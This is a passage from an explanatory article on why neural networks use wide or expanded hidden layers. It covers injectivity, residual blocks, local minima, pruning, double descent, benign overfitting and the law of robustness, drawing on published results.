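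The true threshold is higher still, at about 6.698 according to numerical calculations. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, derived equations for it with methods from statistical physics that were not fully rigorous. Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, proved that the predicted formula is correct and that the threshold is sharp. As the layer and its input grow at a fixed ratio, the probability that the layer is one-to-one tends to 0 if the ratio is below the threshold and to 1 if it is above. Xie also proved that the threshold is between 4 and 7.

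With few inputs the change is gradual. For two inputs and N random units, where N is at least 4, counting the possible patterns of active units gives a probability of 2N(N − 2)/2^N that some inputs become indistinguishable:

| Random ReLU units for two inputs | Chance that the layer loses information |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 8 | 38% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 15 | 1.2% |

These requirements are strict, since a single pair of inputs that the layer can't distinguish violates them, and many tasks don't need them. The three-unit layer that separates the disc from the ring is not one-to-one. Within 30 degrees of each weight vector only one unit is active, so on half the plane the layer reduces two numbers to one. It still separates the classes because they don't depend on the information it discards. If the inputs are bounded, large biases can also keep all the units active, as in Hanin and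 Sellke's construction, and then d units lose no information. But units that are always active are linear, so they don't help the readout.

*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* shows that a deep network can keep all its inputs distinct with an expansion of about 2 from input to output. The network does not have to double its width at every layer, which would make the tenth layer 1,024 times as wide as the input. However wide a layer is, its activations have an intrinsic dimension of at most d, the dimension of the input, and a random projection to slightly more than 2d dimensions can keep all of them distinct.

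The danger of erasing information in a narrow layer influenced the design of MobileNetV2, an image classifier for mobile devices (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018). A residual block usually reduces the number of channels, which are the separate numbers that the network stores at each position in an image, then filters them and increases the number again. MobileNetV2's block instead increases the number first, filters each channel separately and then reduces the number (both orders are described in *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2020). The filtering step cannot create new channels, so without the expansion it would have few to work with.

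Sandler and colleagues left out the activation function after the final reduction, where ReLU would act on a narrow layer with no spare units to preserve what it erased. They report that this improved performance. The residual connections join the narrow layers, so the network is wide only inside its blocks. (Hourglass blocks raise the same choice for language models.)

### Residual blocks with one hidden unit

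Residual connections also weaken the case for expansion. The three-point example needed two ReLU units because the readout had access only to the hidden layer. If the layer's input is added to its output, one unit is enough:

x + 2 ReLU(−x) = |x|

A readout that computes |x| − 1/2 then separates 0 from −1 and 1, although the hidden layer is no wider than the input.

Lin and Jegelka (2018), in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, extended this to any number of inputs. Each of their blocks has one hidden unit, however long its input vector h is, and replaces h with h + v ReLU(u·h + b), where u and v are weight vectors and b is a bias. They prove that a deep enough stack of these blocks, followed by a linear readout, can approximate any function with one output and a finite integral, making the total error over the whole space as small as desired.

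For one input, the construction divides the line into short intervals. Blocks fold and clip the line until each interval has its own height, like the steps of a staircase. Further blocks then correct the heights from the top down, one step per block. A ReLU unit with its threshold just below the highest step is active only on that step, so it can move the step to the target function's value without changing the others. With more inputs, the construction uses the cells of a grid instead of intervals.

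Lin and Jegelka also trained networks to separate the disc of radius 1 from the ring between radii 2 and 3. Fully connected networks with two units per layer learned boundaries of roughly the same shape at every depth and never isolated the disc. The residual networks enclosed the disc when they had two or more blocks, and their boundary became closer to a circle with more blocks.

This doesn't contradict the minimum-width theorems, which exclude residual connections. The residual connection carries all d numbers past the hidden unit, and Lin and Jegelka accept that one could count it as d more units. The total would then be d + 1, the width a fully connected network needs for the same task, but the residual block has far fewer weights, about 2d instead of about d². Hanin and Sellke describe a simpler way to trade width for depth. If every layer can read the original input and add to the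 final output, k layers of one unit can compute the same function as a hidden layer of k units.

A residual connection helps only if the block changes its input enough. In |x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x), the hidden unit contributes a slope of −2 for negative x, which outweighs the connection's slope of 1 and folds the line. If the unit's slope were always between −1 and 1, the block would be one-to-one and could not fold anything. Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026), in *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, extend this to networks with many inputs and smooth activation functions. They show that narrow residual networks leave a corridor, which they call a tunnel, if the blocks contribute too little, as in a neural ODE, or so much that the connection hardly matters, as in an ordinary network.

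In one experiment by Kuehn and colleagues, a 20-layer network of width 2 that scaled each block's contribution by 0.1 left a tunnel through the ring, while a 10-layer network without the scaling enclosed the disc. Large weights could have compensated for the scaling, but the weights started at a moderate size and stayed there during training. The researchers chose good runs to illustrate what each design can do, so the experiments don't show how often training succeeds.

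The wide feed-forward blocks in transformers are better explained by the drawbacks of narrow blocks than by a need to approximate every function, because transformers have residual connections too. The number of blocks in Lin and Jegelka's construction grows with the number of grid cells. A square of side 6, large enough for the disc and ring, has 3,600 cells of side 0.1, and a ten-dimensional cube of side 6 has about 6 × 10¹⁷. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights, only that they exist. Lin and Jegelka suggest that the extra units in ordinary residual blocks may make the networks easier to train, even though they aren't needed to represent a function.

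## Does expansion make training easier?

In one case training is certain to find suitable weights if they exist: when the hidden layer is fixed and only the readout learns. For P training examples, let H be the table of activations, with a row for each example, a column for each hidden unit and a column of ones for the bias. The readout weights w then have to satisfy

H w = y

where y lists the P target values. If H has rank P, its columns span every possible list of P numbers, so a solution exists for any targets, even random ones. In the three-point example, with the readout ah₁ + bh₂ + c, the equations for the inputs −1, 0 and 1 are b + c = y₁, c = y₂ and a + c = y₃, which always have a solution. A readout on the raw input can only fit targets in which y₂ lies halfway between y₁ and y₃.

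Finding the readout weights w is a convex problem. The squared error ‖Hw − y‖² may have flat directions, but every local minimum is a global minimum. Its gradient is 2Hᵀ(Hw − y). When H has rank P, the gradient is zero only where Hw = y, so gradient descent with small enough steps always approaches zero error. When the rank is lower, gradient descent still approaches the lowest error that the layer allows. Convergence can be slow if two examples with different targets produce almost the same activations, because the readout then needs large weights to produce different outputs, and gradient descent takes many steps to reach them.

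A matrix of rank P must have at least P columns, so guaranteeing a fit to 60,000 training images requires 59,999 hidden units and a bias, regardless of the input's width.

### Extra units and poor local minima

When the hidden weights are also trained, the error is no longer convex. If both readout weights are 1, the three-point network computes |x| with hidden weights of either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Halfway between these settings, both hidden weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. The error is higher there than at either setting, which is impossible for a convex function. Training can therefore stop at a poor local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error even though a better setting exists elsewhere.

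Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They trained a student network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network, so a perfect solution existed whenever the student had at least as many units as the teacher. The teacher had k inputs and k ReLU units, with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and its output was the sum of the activations. The inputs followed a normal distribution, and they computed the error over the whole distribution, which rules out overfitting. For each pair of sizes up to 20 units, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points.

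| Teacher units | Runs stuck, student of the same size | Runs stuck, one extra unit | Runs stuck, two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

A computer-assisted proof confirmed that these runs had ended close to true local minima and weren't just progressing slowly. In the smallest case, five of the student's six units each nearly matched a different teacher unit. The sixth pointed about 40 degrees off the direction opposite the remaining teacher unit, and the other five compensated by leaning slightly towards that teacher unit. The remaining squared error was about 2.5% of the variance of the teacher's output in this case, and about 1% with 20 units.

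One extra unit helped less as the teacher grew, so larger networks may need more than two extra units. The student's width matters here relative to the teacher's, not relative to the input's. Safran and Shamir prove that the poor minima remain when the input has more dimensions than the teacher has units. In that case, a student with one more unit than the teacher can still be narrower than its input. Nobody knows how many units the solution to a real task needs, so a wide layer provides a safety margin.

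An extra unit can help by giving the weights new directions to move in. Suppose a student network is stuck at a local minimum, and one of its units is replaced with two copies whose weights are half as large. The output stays the same, but the copies can now move apart. If some such movement lowers the error, the local minimum has become a saddle point. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, prove that adding a single unit turns poor minima into saddle points, under technical conditions that they checked numerically. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove a similar result for symmetric minima and find that less symmetric ones require more added units.

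Adding units doesn't always remove poor local minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher with two inputs and three units for which poor local minima persist however wide the student is. Adding a trainable linear connection from the input straight to the output removes them. The proof uses the identity ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. The connection handles the linear half, and the remaining error has no poor minima as long as the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane and the readout weights are not negative. The result establishes whether poor minima exist, but not how often training from a random start would reach them.

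Zimmermann and colleagues also show that, with two inputs and positive readout weights, the student's weight vectors point in at most twice as many directions as the teacher has units, wherever training can settle. ReLU units that share a direction can be merged into one without changing the output. A 1,000-unit student trained on a three-unit teacher would therefore learn a function that six units could compute.

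*Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) uses this redundancy to recover a teacher network's weights from its outputs. It trains student networks wider than the teacher, groups their units into clusters and reduces them to a network of about the teacher's size. The reconstructed network matched the teacher in most of the tests on small synthetic teachers, and the method also worked on networks trained on MNIST.

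### Fewer units than examples

A trained hidden layer can fit a data set with far fewer units than a fixed one. With n examples, d inputs and m units, there are n equations to satisfy and md hidden weights to adjust, so a width of around n/d could be enough. *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that 2n/d units can fit any targets, with probability 1, if the inputs come from a continuous distribution. For 60,000 examples with 784 inputs, that is 154 units, or about a fifth of the input width. The proof covers smooth activation functions such as tanh but not ReLU.

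The proof starts from a network in which half the units duplicate the other half, with readout weights of the opposite sign, so the output is zero for every input. Because there are at least n adjustable hidden weights, some tiny change to them makes the n outputs proportional to the targets. Scaling up the readout weights then makes the outputs equal to the targets. The smaller the change to the hidden weights, the larger the readout weights must be, so the proof gives no reason to expect a good fit on new inputs.

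Near this starting point, every stationary point has zero error, provided that no readout weight is zero. But in a narrow network, gradient descent can leave this region and get stuck. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a constraint that keeps the hidden weights close to their initial values. They prove that every stationary point of the constrained problem has nearly the lowest possible error, but not that training reaches one. In their experiments on real data, narrow networks did much better with constrained training than with ordinary gradient descent. Some of the advantage of width therefore depends on the training method, and a different method can give narrow networks part of it.

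### Units added for learning and then removed

Steinberg, Advani and Sompolinsky (2020), in *A new role for circuit expansion for learning in neural networks*, tested whether extra units can improve a network even after they are removed. They were motivated by the human cortex, where the number of connections rises quickly after birth and later falls. The teacher, which labeled the examples, was a single readout of 100 inputs that added random noise to its weighted sum before taking the sign. In the main simulations, this noise gave about 7.8% of examples the wrong label. The student had the same structure, so the teacher's own weights were the best possible solution.

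The student learned by max-margin classification, which finds the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest training point. This is a convex problem, but it has a solution only if the training set is separable, and wrong labels eventually make it inseparable. The ordinary student could handle up to about 600 examples. Steinberg and colleagues then gave the readout extra units alongside the original inputs. Each extra unit received a fixed random combination of the inputs and was active when the total exceeded a threshold. The limit rose to about 3,500 examples with 400 extra units and about 7,500 with 900.

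After training, they removed the extra units and kept only the weights on the original inputs. The outcome depended on the coding level:

| Coding level of the extra units | Error on new inputs as examples are added | Effect of removing the extra units |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (sparse) | Falls all the way to the limit | Error falls |
| 50% (dense) | Falls, levels off, then rises | Error rises slightly |

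The sparse student had the lowest error of all after its extra units were removed. Sparse and dense layers raised the limit by about the same amount, so separability alone does not explain the difference in error.

To explain it, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the extra units with pure noise, drawn afresh for each example and unrelated to the input. Such units obviously can't help with new inputs, but during training they can absorb wrong labels that would otherwise distort the useful weights. If the noise has the same variance as the inputs, the error after removal is

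error = arccos(R / √(1 + σ²)) / π

where σ is the size of the teacher's noise and R is the cosine of the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. Before removal, R is multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the share of the squared weights that lies on the noise units. For example, with σ = 0.25, R = 0.95 and r = 0.3, removal would cut the error from 22% to 12.7%.

Sparse units behave much like noise. At a coding level of 2%, an input activates about 8 of 400 units, and two unrelated inputs share only 0.16 active units on average. The readout can therefore correct one example's label through units that are almost exclusive to that example, without affecting the others. Different inputs activate many of the same dense units, so the weights on those units also learn part of the rule, which is why removing them does some harm.

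The extra units do the same job as slack variables, a standard device for tolerating errors in classification. With w for the weights on the original inputs x, and v for the weights on the extra units z, max-margin training solves

minimise ‖w‖² + ‖v‖² subject to y(w·x + v·z) ≥ 1 for every example

Write ξ for the extra units' contribution y(v·z) to an example. The condition becomes y(w·x) ≥ 1 − ξ, so the original weights may fall short by ξ. If the vectors z for different examples are perpendicular and equally long, the smallest ‖v‖² that produces these contributions is proportional to the sum of their squares. The problem is then

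minimise ‖w‖² + C(ξ₁² + ξ₂² + …) subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 − ξ for every example

which is the usual form of max-margin classification with slack, on a network with no extra units. The constant C is smaller when the extra activations are larger, which makes errors cheaper. The match is exact only when the extra units far outnumber the examples, so it is a rough guide to simulations in which 400 units faced up to 3,500 examples.

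In the noise-unit model, when few labels are wrong, the best student is the smallest one that can fit all the examples. Above a noise level of about σ = 0.5, where 15% of labels are wrong, adding more units always helps. Adding sparse units and then removing them also helped when the teacher's rule had a quadratic part that the student could not represent, because that part acts as noise.

The benefit largely disappears when the training method allows errors. Logistic regression penalises errors without forbidding them, so it can train on an inseparable set. When Steinberg and colleagues used it, the student without extra units came closest to the teacher's weights, at least for the learning rates they tried. The extra units had helped by compensating for a training method that requires a perfect fit. They did not help by removing poor local minima, because both versions of the problem are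 convex.

### Linear layers that fold away

Extra linear units do not change the set of functions a network can compute, so any benefit from them must come from training. In *ExpandNets*, Guo, Alvarez and Salzmann (2018) worked with small image classifiers that use convolutions, layers that apply the same weights at every position in an image. They replaced each convolution with three in a row, with no activation function between them, and gave the intermediate layers four times as many channels as the original. After training, they multiplied each set of three together to get back a network of exactly the original size.

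On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this raised MobileNet's accuracy from 66.5% to 69.4% and MobileNetV2's from 63.8% to 65.6%. A small version of ShuffleNetV2 gained only 0.5 points.

A linear expansion makes the effective step size in training depend on the weights themselves. For example, if a single weight w is written as a product ab, a gradient step of size η changes w by about −η(a² + b²)g instead of −ηg, where g is the slope of the error with respect to w. *DO-Conv* (2020), which expands convolutions in a similar way, cites an earlier proof that such factoring can speed up the training of deep linear networks. Guo and colleagues found that gradients from different batches of examples conflicted less in their expanded networks.

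They also tested whether longer training or better starting weights could explain the gain. The original MobileNets still did worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, when trained for as long as the expanded ones. Starting the original MobileNet from the folded weights of an untrained expanded network gave 66.4% on ImageNet, no better than starting from the usual weights.

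However, width accounts for only part of the gain. In a small network on CIFAR-10, splitting large convolutions into several smaller ones raised accuracy from 78.6% to 79.2%. Splitting them and also using four times as many channels raised it to 80.3%. Roughly a third of the improvement came from the splitting, though differences this small are close to the variation between runs. Expanding only the fully connected layers made no difference, and the method was less effective on AlexNet, a larger network.

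### Pruning a trained network

If a smaller network can represent a solution but training it directly does not find that solution, then some of a larger network's size helps with finding the solution, not representing it. The student-teacher experiments and ExpandNets both show this pattern. Pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, provides similar evidence in larger systems. However, most pruning removes individual weights and keeps the number of units the same, so it is evidence about surplus connections more than about width. Zhang and colleagues note that removing whole channels does more damage.

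Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, studied ResNet50, an image classifier, with 90% of its weights removed. They compared three methods for choosing which weights to keep. AC/DC alternates between training all the weights and training only the largest. RigL keeps the network sparse but uses the gradients of missing connections to decide which to restore. STR gradually shrinks weights to zero. Gadhikar and colleagues took the connections that each method had chosen and trained them again from different starting weights:

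| ImageNet accuracy | AC/DC | RigL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 74.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Same connections, random start | 70.6% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| Same connections, learned signs, random sizes | 74.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Same connections, learned sizes, random signs | 70.9% | 72.4% | 68.4% |

The sparse network can represent the solution, but when trained from a random start it falls 2 to 5 points short. Starting with the correct sign for each weight closes the gap, while starting with the correct sizes barely helps. These signs are mostly set early in the original training run, when weights can still change sign easily. Gadhikar and colleagues tried to make sign changes easier in sparse networks by writing each weight as the product of two parameters, much as in a linear expansion. This improved training from scratch, but methods that begin with the full network still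 did better.

Learning the signs may not require training every weight throughout. *AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) examines what AC/DC gains from its dense phases, when all the weights train. When removed weights return, many have large gradients, so they can grow quickly and displace weights that had been kept. Late sign changes also happen mainly in these phases. On CIFAR-100, shortening each dense phase from ten passes through the data to three barely reduced accuracy.

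Nittala and colleagues then replaced the later dense phases with phases that train only the current weights and the missing weights with the largest gradients. In a CIFAR-100 network that ends with 5% of its weights, adding another 10% in these phases gave 73.9% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for AC/DC and 71.6% for RigL. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 with 5% of its weights reached 73.1%, matching AC/DC's published result with 54% less computation in theory. In a single run with GPT-2, keeping 20% of the weights, the new method had a lower perplexity than AC/DC (21.3 compared with 23.0).

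The method still begins by training the full network, and most of the final signs settle during that first stage. The experiments therefore show that most of the surplus weights are unnecessary later in training, but they don't show that training could have started without them.

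## Why does the added capacity not ruin generalisation?

The units that help a network fit its training set also help it fit the mistakes in that set. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes the textbook advice as choosing a model large enough to fit the pattern but too small to fit the noise.

Large networks go against this advice and often do well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) discusses a 2016 experiment in which convolutional networks that generalised well on photographs could also fit the same photographs with random labels. Their success therefore depends on which of the many possible fits training produces.

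### The peak at 100 features

Take a random-features model with 20 inputs, N hidden units and 100 noisy training examples. If several settings of the readout weights fit the examples equally well, training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights (the smallest norm).

The effect of the noise is easiest to calculate if the activations are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With n examples and label noise of variance σ², the noise then adds on average

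σ² × N/(n − N − 1) if N is below n − 1

σ² × n/(N − n − 1) if N is above n + 1

to the squared error on new inputs. For 100 examples this gives:

| Hidden units | Added error, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

As in the simulation with 128 inputs and 512 examples, the error peaks when the number of units matches the number of examples, not the number of inputs, and then falls again as more units are added. This rise and second fall is called double descent.

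*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) traces the peak to the smallest singular value of the table of activations H, which is the least that H stretches any weight vector it does not send to zero. For a 100 by 100 table of random numbers, this value is usually below 0.1, so fitting noise of size 1 in the corresponding direction requires weights of size 10 or more. With 400 units instead of 100, the value is about 10, and weights of size 0.1 are enough.

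Real activations are not independent, because the same 20 inputs determine all of them. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, explain why the peak still stays at 100. In large layers, the activations behave like a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise, which comes from the nonlinearity. The linear part spans at most 20 directions, and the noise fills the rest.

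When the labels were very noisy, d'Ascoli and colleagues found two peaks in test error as they added examples, one where the number of examples equalled the input dimension and one where it equalled the number of parameters. Input dimension can therefore produce a separate peak, but the peak depends on how that dimension compares with the number of examples, not with the width.

Belkin and colleagues found the peak in real data. With 10,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, it came at 10,000 random features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. When they instead trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 images in ten classes, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and class. A network of that size has only about 50 hidden units, so its hidden layer was still much narrower than its input when it passed the peak.

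### Why the error falls again

With more than 100 units, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the 100 examples. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Each step adds a multiple of Hᵀ(y − Hw) to the weights, so they always remain a combination of the rows of H. Only one such combination fits the targets y:

w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y, with ‖w‖² = yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y

Any other exact fit equals w plus a vector that H sends to zero. This vector is perpendicular to w, so adding it makes the weight vector longer.

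An added unit can't increase the smallest norm, since the old weights still fit if the new unit gets a weight of zero. But a smaller norm does not always mean a different function. Replacing every unit with two copies and halving the readout weights halves the squared norm and leaves the output unchanged. A fair comparison multiplies the squared norm by N, which gives

N‖w‖² = yᵀ(HHᵀ/N)⁻¹y

As the layer widens, the random fluctuations in HHᵀ/N shrink and it approaches K, the matrix of kernel values for each pair of examples, as in Rahimi and Recht's random features. Because matrix inversion is convex, these fluctuations increase the scaled norm on average. Each added unit therefore lowers the expected scaled norm, which approaches yᵀK⁻¹y.

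Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with ten points on a line. The exact fit with 40 random ReLU units is jagged and has a scaled norm of about 695. With 4,000 units the curve is much smoother and the norm is about 159. Smoothness helps if the true function is smooth, as it seems to be for MNIST, where the infinitely wide kernel model did better than every finite layer. But *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* shows that once features far outnumber examples, test error matches that of the infinite-width kernel, so more width no longer helps.

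The peak also depends on how strongly training penalises large weights. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the training error. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, choosing the best λ at each width removes the peak, and test error then only falls as the layer widens. If the labels are clean enough, the best λ in a very wide layer is practically zero, so it is best to fit the training examples exactly.

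Width alone does not ensure that a model that fits its training data will generalise. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) tested products of weight matrices by drawing random weights until a draw fitted the training data. As the matrices widened, the selected fits generalised worse, and eventually no better than a random draw that ignored the data. Wilson, by contrast, argues that in larger neural networks good fits vastly outnumber bad ones, and cites experiments in which guessing weights was competitive with gradient training. These claims concern different models, and greater depth improved the guesses even for matrix products. But the matrix result rules out the general claim that most exact fits of a wide model generalise well.

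### When fitting noise is harmless

Overfitting is benign if a model fits noisy labels exactly and its error on new inputs still approaches the lowest possible. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm fit. The data must have a few directions of high variance, which carry the pattern, and very many of low variance, where the model can fit the noise with little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

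Suppose there are 100 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.0001. In the weak directions, each example has a component of length about 1, nearly perpendicular to those of the other examples. The readout can therefore fit one example's label by adding a multiple of that example's component to its weights. A new input overlaps with this component by only about 0.01, so a correction of size 1 changes the new prediction by about 0.01. A hundred such corrections with random signs add about 1% of the noise variance to the new prediction. The sparse extra units in the experiments by Steinberg and colleagues absorbed wrong labels in much the same way.

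In general, the noise adds an error of roughly

σ² × (k/n + n/R)

where k is the number of strong directions and R is the participation ratio of the variances in the remaining ones. In the example this comes to 0.10 + 0.01 times the noise variance. The first term is the usual cost of estimating ten weights from 100 noisy examples.

The weak directions must also have little total variance. If each had a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, the minimum-norm fit would also use them to fit about half of the pattern, and predictions on new inputs would lose that half. Extra units therefore make overfitting benign only if they add many weak directions with similar variances and a small total variance.

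When these conditions fail, overfitting can be tempered or catastrophic. It is tempered if the extra error settles at a level that depends on the amount of noise, and catastrophic if even a little noise ruins the predictions. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) gives a classic example of tempered overfitting, which is copying the label of the nearest training example. With unlimited data, this method has at most twice the lowest possible error.

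*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) points out that all exact fits memorise the same amount of noise. If 10% of 1,000 two-class labels are wrong, the noise amounts to about 469 bits. The fits differ in how much of this noise affects their predictions on new inputs.

In trained two-layer networks, how much overfitting harms generalisation can depend on the number of inputs. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes an earlier result for data in which every true label is the same and some training labels are flipped. With n training examples, overfitting was benign when the number of inputs was at least on the order of n² log n (about 46,000 for 100 examples), but only tempered with a single input.

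The training algorithm matters too, because it determines which norm the fit minimises. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, note that Adam, a widely used optimiser, in some settings minimises the largest weight instead of the sum of squares. They prove that overfitting can be benign for this norm too, under similar conditions. Overfitting is not always benign for fits that minimise the sum of absolute weights. Earlier work had found it benign for normally distributed inputs, but with inputs that take only two values, the extra error can grow with the logarithm of the number of examples.

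### What a wide layer learns from few examples

Two equally wide layers can learn very different things from the same data, because each makes some functions cheaper than others in terms of the norm. The kernel of a very wide layer shows which ones. It breaks down into uncorrelated functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each with an eigenvalue η:

k(x, x′) = η₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + η₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

If the network computes a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …, its scaled squared norm is a₁²/η₁ + a₂²/η₂ + …, so functions with small eigenvalues are expensive. For a target with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, training on n examples behaves approximately as if it minimised

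(a₁ − c₁)² + (a₂ − c₂)² + … + κ(a₁²/η₁ + a₂²/η₂ + …)

Setting the derivative for each coefficient to zero gives

aᵢ = cᵢ × ηᵢ/(ηᵢ + κ)

The network therefore learns nearly all of a component whose eigenvalue is far above κ and almost nothing of one whose eigenvalue is far below it. Adding examples lowers κ. When the network fits the training data exactly, the learned shares ηᵢ/(ηᵢ + κ) add up to n, the number of examples, so 100 examples are enough to learn 100 functions fully or a larger number partially.

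If neither the 20 inputs nor the random weights have a preferred direction, all functions of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. ReLU units then give the largest eigenvalues to the constant and the 20 linear functions, which use up about 21 of the 100 shares. The remaining 79 must cover 209 quadratic functions and all the more complex ones, so the network learns at most about 38% of the quadratic part, however wide the layer is. *The generalization error of random features regression* cites a general version of this limit for d inputs. With between d and d² examples, a random-features model can learn only the linear part of a target, and with between d² and d³ it can also learn the quadratic part.

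The activation function can change these priorities completely. If the units compute the absolute value of a weighted sum, without biases, then x and −x produce identical activations and every linear function has an eigenvalue of zero. Such a layer may still fit 100 random examples exactly, but it learns nothing about a linear target. It is well suited to the three-point problem, whose solution is |x| − 1/2. (Theorists have applied the same account to the cerebellum.)

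Wilson gives an example that uses polynomials instead of a neural network. He fits polynomials of degree 15 with a penalty that rises with the degree of each term, so the fit uses high-degree terms only when lower-degree ones are not enough. Across three problems and a range of sample sizes, the penalised polynomials did at least as well as unpenalised ones of degree 2 or 15. He argues that extra capacity is harmless when the model also prefers simple solutions, and he supports this with generalisation bounds based on how far a trained model can be compressed.

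### Smooth fits need many parameters

A large model may also be necessary for a smooth fit. The law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved, concerns the Lipschitz constant L of a fitted function, which is the fastest rate at which its output changes as the input moves. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d inputs more closely than the noise level, then L must be at least on the order of

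√(nd/p)

Keeping L bounded therefore takes about nd parameters, while n are enough just to fit the data.

The argument works by counting functions. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most inputs, varying by about L/√d. The chance that one such function, fixed in advance, matches the noise in n labels is roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

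A network with d inputs, one hidden layer and one output has roughly d parameters per hidden unit. For n training examples, the law therefore requires about n hidden units, while fitting alone takes about n/d. With 60,000 examples and 784 inputs, the law requires about 60,000 units, an expansion ratio of about 77, while fitting alone takes about 77 units, a ratio of about 0.1.

The law shows that a small network can't be smooth, but it does not guarantee that a large one will be. It also assumes that slowly varying functions are nearly constant over the data, which holds for normally distributed inputs but not for every data set. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains the weaker bound √(n/p), so about n parameters may be enough for some data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a recent extension from squared error to common classification losses.

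### When the network learns its features

Much of this theory keeps the hidden weights fixed. If they are trained, width can also affect which features the network learns. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained networks to identify the sideways shift applied to each MNIST digit. They then froze the hidden layers and trained a new readout to identify the digit.

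The widest network had one hidden layer of 2,000 units and the narrowest had 20 layers of 250, with about the same number of parameters. Accuracy on the shifts hardly depended on width, but accuracy on the digits rose quickly up to 784 units, the size of the input, and more slowly after that. At 784 units, the new readout did only as well as one trained directly on the pixels. The gains up to that width may therefore come from keeping information that narrower layers discarded, while the gains beyond it suggest more useful features. The narrower networks were also deeper, so the test does not isolate the effect of width. In a second test, on CIFAR-100, all the networks had the same depth, and the wider ones again transferred better.

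Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation for why a wider layer keeps more features. In their model, several tasks share one hidden layer of linear units, and the best layer keeps the features with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength in that task. Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, while a rare task makes up the other 1% and has one feature of strength 1. The rare feature's utility is 0.01, and nine of the common task's features have higher utility, so the layer needs ten units to keep the rare one.

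Smaller models briefly learned the rare task whenever it appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks resumed. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, where only the larger ones learned tasks that were both rare and complex. However, the OLMo models differ in total size, and the simplified model's hidden layer is no wider than its input, so the larger models' advantage does not depend on expansion.

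Learned features do not remove the danger of overfitting. Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, studied networks whose p hidden units square a weighted sum of d inputs. With few examples and weak regularisation, the error can pass through four stages as width increases:

| Stage | Error, up to constants | What the added units do |
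|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Falls as a power of p | Capture more of the target |
| Before the exact fit | pd/n | Fit noise |
| After the exact fit | n/(pd) | Reduce the effect of the noise |
| Wide | Constant | Almost nothing |

The middle stages resemble the random-features peak, with the number of parameters pd in place of the number of features. Well-chosen weight decay, which penalises large weights, removes these stages. Stopping at the right width also removes them, and both methods reach the best possible rate of improvement. Once the layer is as wide as its input, more units do not enlarge the set of functions that this network can compute. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but its predictions closely matched simulations with 400 inputs.

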